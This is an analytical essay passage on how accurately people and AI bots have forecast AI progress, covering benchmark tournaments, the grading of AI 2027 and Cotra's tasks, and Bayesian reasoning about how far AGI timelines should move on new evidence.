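AI systems can now take these tests, and on short-range questions they have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it, so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. For yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

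Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, and six of the top ten. Choosing the right bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models were now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had argued that they could not compete. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the Metaculus results support his claim.

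The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison, ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

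Parity on the market questions may also be less impressive than it sounds, because two forecasters who both stay near a good price will get similar scores regardless of how good their own judgment is. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had reliably beaten the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment pointed out earlier in the year that ForecastBench's longer-range questions, which depend more on judgment, had not yet been decided.

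Developers also can't avoid the wait by testing today's models on questions from 2006, because the models were trained on text about what happened next. Telling them to ignore that information doesn't remove it.

### From months to decades

Forecasters can correct some errors without learning anything new about the world. Platt scaling uses past forecasts with known outcomes to fit a curve that turns each stated probability into a better calibrated one. The new log odds are a + b × the old log odds, and a computer chooses the a and b that would have given the best scores on the past forecasts. For an overconfident forecaster, the best values might be a = 0 and b = 0.5, which replace the odds with their square root. A 90% forecast (odds of 9 to 1) then becomes 75% (3 to 1). In two Metaculus tournaments, this kind of correction improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by about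 0.016 on average.

Platt scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as b is positive, so it improves calibration without changing discrimination. It would help Carla, who sorts events well but exaggerates, but it would not help someone who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. It also needs past outcomes, and a curve fitted to six-month questions about elections and company results is no good reason to lower someone's 90% for AGI by 2050 to 75%. The errors people make about decades may differ in kind or even in direction.

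One such error could come from expecting that little will change, a habit that serves forecasters well over a few months. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as no. Over decades, small chances of change add up, and an error in estimating them that hardly matters over a few months can become very large. An event with a 0.5% chance each month has a 3% chance of happening within six months and a 70% chance within twenty years. With a 1% chance each month, those figures are 6% and 91%. It would take about 340 independent six-month questions to tell the two monthly rates apart reliably.

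## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Several founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too early. Since about 2021, people forecasting scores on particular tests have more often guessed too low than too high, superforecasters most of all. The same person could easily make both mistakes, because the first was about AI that could do everything and the second was about AI that could do one well-defined thing.

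### The founders' predictions

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early predictions and found that Simon did not expect machines to replace all human workers. He thought people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, including operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

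In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Some early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thinking. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion forty years after Simon's prediction, but it could do almost nothing except play chess.

I. J. Good, who wrote about the "ultraintelligent machine", made several forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In 11 years, his central date had moved about 15 years later, so the expected wait had grown from 20 years to about 24.

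The most extravagant prediction of the period may have been fabricated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained errors, such as misspelling the name of the robot it described and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did, however, write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

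Other researchers were more cautious. In 1972, a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists, who worked in or near AI, when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group gave the longest estimate and was right. However, the survey came near the end of the boom, which Muehlhauser dates from 1956 to 1973, and some respondents may have been more optimistic a few years earlier.

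Few AI experts promised investors human-level AI in the 1980s, though people often count the decade as the second time such forecasts failed. Muehlhauser reads the histories as showing that most of the excitement was about expert systems, which were programs with narrow commercial uses. Some of these worked, including one that configured computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but the field still disappointed its investors that decade.

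Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*. They could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection he examined came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection therefore contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasters.

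Forecasters can keep saying that AI is twenty years away without necessarily being wrong. Someone who believes that AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should always give a median of 20 years. If that belief is correct, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after 70 years is 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. The long wait is therefore evidence that 3.4% was too high for most of that period, but weaker evidence than the jokes about these forecasts suggest.

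### The 2022 tournament

Most of the early predictions had no probabilities and no agreed test, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had both. From June to October 2022, its participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many shorter-range developments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and were rewarded both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people more accurate.

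That summary swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts among the 169 participants. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The counts of experts by field also add up to 80: 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

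| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But AI results are correlated, so the forecasters' errors were closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. The experts' figures also come from at most 32 AI specialists.

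Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in a contest on AI benchmarks that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that both AI experts and superforecasters gave very little probability to scores as high as those models achieved on tests such as MATH. In the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd both did better than either group.

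The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

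The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't. Given the climate results, it could also be that specialists tend to be hopeful about their own subject, and the AI experts happened to work on one that was advancing quickly. Two fields are too few to decide between these explanations.

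Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, as the Forecasting Research Institute also reported. But the typical individual was no more accurate than simple rules predicting either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still not clearly better than assuming the trend would continue.

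These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rule of predicting no change would have missed all four AI results in the table. Still, anyone whose forecast of AI progress differs from the trend should be able to explain why, because departing from the trend did not make the tournament's forecasters more accurate on the whole.

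Accuracy on these questions had no clear link with beliefs about long-range risk, but there were only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had hardly changed anyone's views. The next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

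### People who follow AI, one year ahead

Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, answered a survey about the coming year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

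| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
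| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and anyone who answered after that had much less of the year's progress left to predict. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

Respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low, partly because the starting figure was out of date. The true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern. They were too sceptical about biological and similar risks, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of those risks from medium to high, which it did.

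People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

The scenario *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it includes many dated predictions. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, it raised that estimate to roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

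The apparent acceleration may be real, but the two estimates don't cover the same predictions. For the August estimate, the team dropped some old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing in late 2025. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers when the scenario began, which makes the scenario look further behind on that measure even if nothing has changed since.

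A percentage doesn't capture some of the scenario's errors. In the scenario, China's government has merged the country's AI projects and given them first claim on computing power by mid-2026. The team saw no sign of this and counted it as an error. The scenario also put Chinese models six months behind American ones, which the team thought was about right. One index put the gap at about four months. The largest error was on public salience, or how many people name AI as an important issue. The scenario's score on this may have improved since, because the Center for AI Safety reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in September, but the team had published no newer grades by late November.

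Outsiders had begun checking the scenario within months. In August 2025, readers of *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. The record was 80.9% at the end of the year. Another reader used the scenario's accelerating curve to derive an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR's longest measurement was 1.5 hours in April 2026 and just over three hours that May. On both measures, the scenario predicted progress at least four months too early.

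Even if progress is only three quarters as fast as the scenario predicted, the scenario is still a remarkably good forecast by the standards of this subject. Most people in April 2025 expected far less progress than followed. But its correct predictions are mostly about the automation of coding, where a measurable trend already existed. They provide little evidence about the scenario's more dramatic events, which are still to come.

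### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Cotra chose five kinds of activity and named two tasks for each. She gave the easier one about an 80% chance of being within AI's reach by the end of the year and the harder one about 20%. She checked them in mid-August:

| Activity | Task given 80% | Status in August | Task given 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
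| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

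Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. It was harder to judge whether AI could write the research paper. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but some mathematicians doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough for a paper.

Events in the autumn removed most of that doubt. Retraction Watch reported that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, most of the problems needed only one prompt. I would count the task as done.

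Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities look more accurate than that suggests. She gave five of the ten tasks an 80% chance of being completed by the end of 2026 and the other five a 20% chance, which implies about five completions. AI had completed four by October, counting the visual novel and the mathematics paper, and the four-minute film would make five. Ten tasks are too few to establish much, and a year with several early successes can still end close to the forecast.

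Her time-horizon forecast has turned out too low, though not wildly so. In January, the longest measured 50% horizon was under five hours. In November, Faisal reported a horizon of a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is at her 80th percentile, well above her median of 24 hours. METR had added longer tasks by then, so the measurement isn't quite the one she forecast.

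Cotra also expected slightly more Americans to be optimistic than pessimistic about AI at the end of 2026. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more people negative than positive in every one. She had tied her forecast to one pollster's method, so the comparison doesn't formally settle it, but it suggests she was wrong. Her forecasts, like those of the 421 survey respondents and *AI 2027*, seem to have been more accurate about the models than about the public's reaction to them.

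### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's forecasts have had less time to be tested, but some are already out of date. In wave 8, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left in 2026.

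In 2025, GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the same ratio applies to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a rough estimate of the 80% horizon now is seven hours. This is twice what the panel expected by the end of 2026, and close to the eight hours that the median expert expected for 2030.

AI models reached the panel's forecast for a programming benchmark even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

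The forecast was clearly too low, but the evidence for the jump is weaker than it sounds. A reader of the post noted that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. With so few problems, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The question also asked for the best score anyone would record. Because a lucky run can raise that record and an unlucky one can't lower it, forecasters should predict a little more than they think models can reliably score.

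The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Only one had been solved by 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy and colleagues reported that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30% and a quarter more than 81%.

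Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem within a year or a year and a half. Those with low forecasts tended to dismiss corporate announcements. They argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the Millennium problems.

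Fifteen months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, as Terence Tao reported, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the same behaviour without any outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed that month. Hassabis named the wrong company but was only a few months early, so his remark was a better guide than the median expert, despite his commercial interest.

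Yet some of the panelists who gave low probabilities may still score well, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that he put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both well above the experts' forecasts.

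A solution published in September 2026 cannot count until September 2028 at the earliest, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no. A forecaster who gave AI a 60% chance of solving a problem by then, but overlooked the two-year wait, will score worse than one who thought it impossible. The only earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after the solution was published. A similar delay now would last until 2033, and the 2030 question would also resolve as no, though computer-checked proofs should shorten the delay.

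Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect it any sooner. In *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), Metaculus asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. A few months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of its happening before 2030. Only 17 people had contributed, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expected.

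### Why tests fall first

In mathematics and programming, forecasters can write precise questions about test scores, and developers can train models on similar problems because a computer can check the answers. The easiest forecasting questions to write are therefore often about the abilities that improve fastest. Cotra acknowledges that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

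AI has progressed more slowly on practical work. In August it was nowhere near able to plan her wedding, although each part of the job, such as emailing caterers or keeping a guest list, sounds much easier than research mathematics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its benchmark index. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the sceptic Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

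Both Cotra and the 421 survey respondents underestimated AI revenue for 2025 by nearly half. Revenue is a practical measure, so it would be too simple to conclude that benchmark scores improve faster than AI's usefulness and that forecasters should discount them. Customers were evidently willing to pay for systems that could not do a whole job. Forecasters had trouble predicting how people would respond to AI. People spent more on it and worried less about it than forecasters expected.

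Much of this record also depends on forecasters grading their own predictions, and the grades can depend on how carefully they check. The AI Futures Project grades its own *AI 2027*, and Cotra grades her own forecasts. She had help from two AI models, one of which at first judged that AI had passed her four-minute film test. When she asked for the best examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, so she didn't count the test as passed.

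People who grade their own forecasts don't always grade them generously, and Cotra has been quick to publish her mistakes. The greater risk is that an author can make many reasonable choices about which predictions to count and how to read the vague ones, and those choices can all favour the same conclusion. The 2022 tournament, which produced the least flattering results of all, left much less room for this because its organisers fixed the questions three years in advance and were grading other people's forecasts.

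## How far should a belief move when new evidence arrives?

Someone who has repeatedly underestimated AI should expect more of it than before, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. We multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a 20% belief has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which raises the belief to 33%.

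Evidence should not change a belief if it is equally likely whether the belief is true or false, however impressive the evidence is. For example, an impressive new AI model is evidence that AGI will arrive by 2035 only if such a model was more likely in a world where AGI arrives by then than in one where it doesn't. People who see the same model and agree on Bayes' rule can still disagree about the ratio of these two probabilities, and most disputes about how far to update beliefs about AI are disagreements about this ratio.

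The same evidence can also push different people in opposite directions. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2033 if AI progress is generally fast, 50% if it is steady and 5% if it is slow. A year of steady progress then follows. The chance of such a year was 30% if progress is generally fast, 80% if it is steady and 20% if it is slow. Someone who began with 60% on fast, 30% on steady and 10% on slow should lower their chance of AGI by 2033 from about 70% to 64%. Someone who began with 10% on fast, 30% on steady and 60% on slow should raise theirs from 27% to 39%.

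A person can also become less confident in very early dates and more confident in slightly later ones. Redwood Research saw some support for both changes in the evidence from 2025. Progress had not been unusually fast, which made full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely, but the steady trend in METR's time horizons gave some reason to expect it by 2033. On balance, Redwood still took the year's evidence as a reason to expect automation later.

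### Expecting to be more worried later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) after noticing that people became much more worried whenever they tried a better AI model, even if they had expected it to be better. If they could predict that they would become more worried, they should have been more worried already.

In one of his examples, someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is far away and hard to picture, so they may guess that seeing a scary smart model would only raise their estimate to 20%. That gives them an estimate of 18% today, which will jump to 50% when the model they expected appears.

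Today's belief has to equal the average of the beliefs one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. The direction of a change can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make them slightly more confident, but there is also a 1% chance that it will make them far less confident, so the two possible changes balance out on average.

A person can be fairly relaxed about AI now and still reasonably expect to worry more later. Carlsmith compares this to being in a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If the river has no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so a mile before the fall would have been. They will most likely see no sign, and their risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably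 harmless is in a similar position. But a rise from 8% to 10% is small, and this reasoning doesn't justify a jump to 50%.

The averaging rule also limits how likely large increases are. If a belief of 10% had more than an even chance of reaching 20%, the average of the later beliefs would be above 10%. A belief therefore has at most a one in two chance of ever doubling and at most a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in five million. Anyone who believes that should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of disaster should think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever drop to 99%.

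Carlsmith broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He had given a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then, so the 5% implied only about an 8% risk if it did. He realised that if he were facing such a machine, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied.

Carlsmith's argument depends on trusting one's future reaction. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel certain of a crash once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to cancel the trip. Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more. This is reasonable for a question like what the models can do, but living through a panic among friends may also distort a person's judgment.

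He also warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. A person who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should say "oops" and move to 10%, even though such a large change should have been very unlikely under the rule. Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from the evidence, but real people discover mistakes in their own thinking and should correct them at once.

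### A test for too much movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to check, without judging the evidence, whether people change their minds too much. The method adds up the squares of all the changes in a person's belief about a yes-or-no event. If the person follows Bayes' rule from a sound starting belief of p, and the event is eventually settled, this total should average p(1 − p). For a starting belief of 20%, that is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

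Suppose a belief stands at 20% and a single announcement will settle the matter. One time in five, the belief rises to 100%, a squared change of 0.64. The other four times it falls to zero, a squared change of 0.04. The average squared change is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If the news comes in two stages, the belief might first move to 40% or zero with equal probability, and then from 40% to 100% or zero. The squared changes from the two stages still add up to 0.16 on average, and this average total is the same for any number of stages.

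The result gives a rough idea of how much movement is normal. If a 20% belief will be settled in ten years and the news arrives evenly, the squared changes should average 0.016 a year, or a typical yearly change of about 13 percentage points. A forecaster who moves from 20% to either 33% or 7% in a year is therefore moving by a normal amount.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who changed their beliefs a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a lasting habit. Prices in a large sports betting market moved about the right amount. Overreacting to news or forgetting older evidence causes too much movement, while clinging to a first impression causes too little.

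A belief that goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, up to 60% and down to zero has squared changes that add up to 0.70, more than four times the average of 0.16. But a careful forecaster who receives contradictory news will sometimes have a path like that. According to Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a single path that starts at 20% must reach a total of about 2.2, or about six swings between 20% and 80%, before a Bayesian would have less than a 5% chance of producing it. Their main test combines many questions and needs a total of at least 3, or about 19 settled questions that start at 20%.

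AGI is a single unresolved question. Splitting it into AGI by 2028, by 2029 and so on doesn't help much, because the answers depend on the same events. Forecasters also mostly publish median dates, which have no natural scale for judging how large a change is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, unless we know how uncertain a person was, any sequence of expected values could be likely for some Bayesian. For example, a five-year move is large for someone who was sure of the date to within one year but small for someone who was sure only to within thirty.

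*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. AI news is mostly weak evidence, such as another benchmark record, with an occasional strong piece, so the same people could easily make both mistakes.

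### Two forecasters' dates since 2018

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have one of the longest public records of revising their AI timelines. The table shows Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AGI will arrive, taken from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) and the two main updates that followed.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Stated reason |
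|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Starting point, inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | None, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and slower gains from pretraining |
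| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None for this small change |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | Close to the start of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

Lifland started later and changed more gradually:

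| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Starting point, close to Karnofsky's forecast |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He doesn't remember exactly, but probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's earlier dates |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
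| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the team's model, and better machine learning scores than he expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | Much the same as Kokotajlo's |
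| November 2026 | Close to the start of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The last row of each table is approximate, because the team gave a joint range of 35–65% for AGI before 2028. The early rows are also less precise than they look, because the series mixes several milestones. Kokotajlo's 2020 forecast was about a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was about the automation of remote jobs.

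Kokotajlo's biggest change, twenty years in less than a year, is the least explained. GPT-3 appeared during those months, but the project doesn't mention it. The late 2025 revisions were much smaller but got far more attention. If we treat his medians as averages, the squared changes add up to about 810, nearly all from 2020. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule for dates, that total is normal for someone whose uncertainty in 2018 had a standard deviation of about 28 years, which seems reasonable for a person who thought AGI might come in 2040 or 2100. The squared changes after November 2020 add up to only about 13, which is normal for a standard deviation of less than four years. So he hasn't changed his mind unusually often or far, though this doesn't show that his dates are right.

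Lifland, by contrast, moved his forecast to an earlier date five times in a row, by 29 years in total, which suggests that his first date was too late and that he then reacted too slowly. He explains that in 2021 he discounted the opinions of people in AI safety because the field attracts those who expect AGI soon. That was sensible, but he seems to have discounted them too much.

His reasons also vary in quality. Benchmark scores above his forecast are evidence about AI. Spending time with people who have shorter timelines is evidence only if they know something he doesn't, and it could have moved him just as far if they were wrong.

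### A longer date and a shorter one

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in late 2025 mostly because it had found better ways to model AI's help with research. The team said in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced its new model, that these improvements had changed its views more than new evidence had. This was mainly a correction of the "oops" kind, so the later dates were mostly not a sign that AI had slowed down.

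In April 2026, new evidence led Kokotajlo to move his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland to move his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had previously thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR revised its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Customers were also paying for AI programming tools. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year.

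Between these two updates, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline for an AI catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened with the news that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project listed five articles with similar errors, in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. Some implied that the team had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Several compared the earlier most likely year with a new median, or mistook a date calculated from Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own.

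The most likely year and the median can be far apart. A forecast might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still leave a 60% chance that AGI comes after 2028. Kokotajlo's median had still moved back by more than two years since the scenario came out, from 2028 to December 2030, and the team admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. The scenario's title, *AI 2027*, was also likely to make people think its authors expected AGI in 2027.

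### Did they move too far in November?

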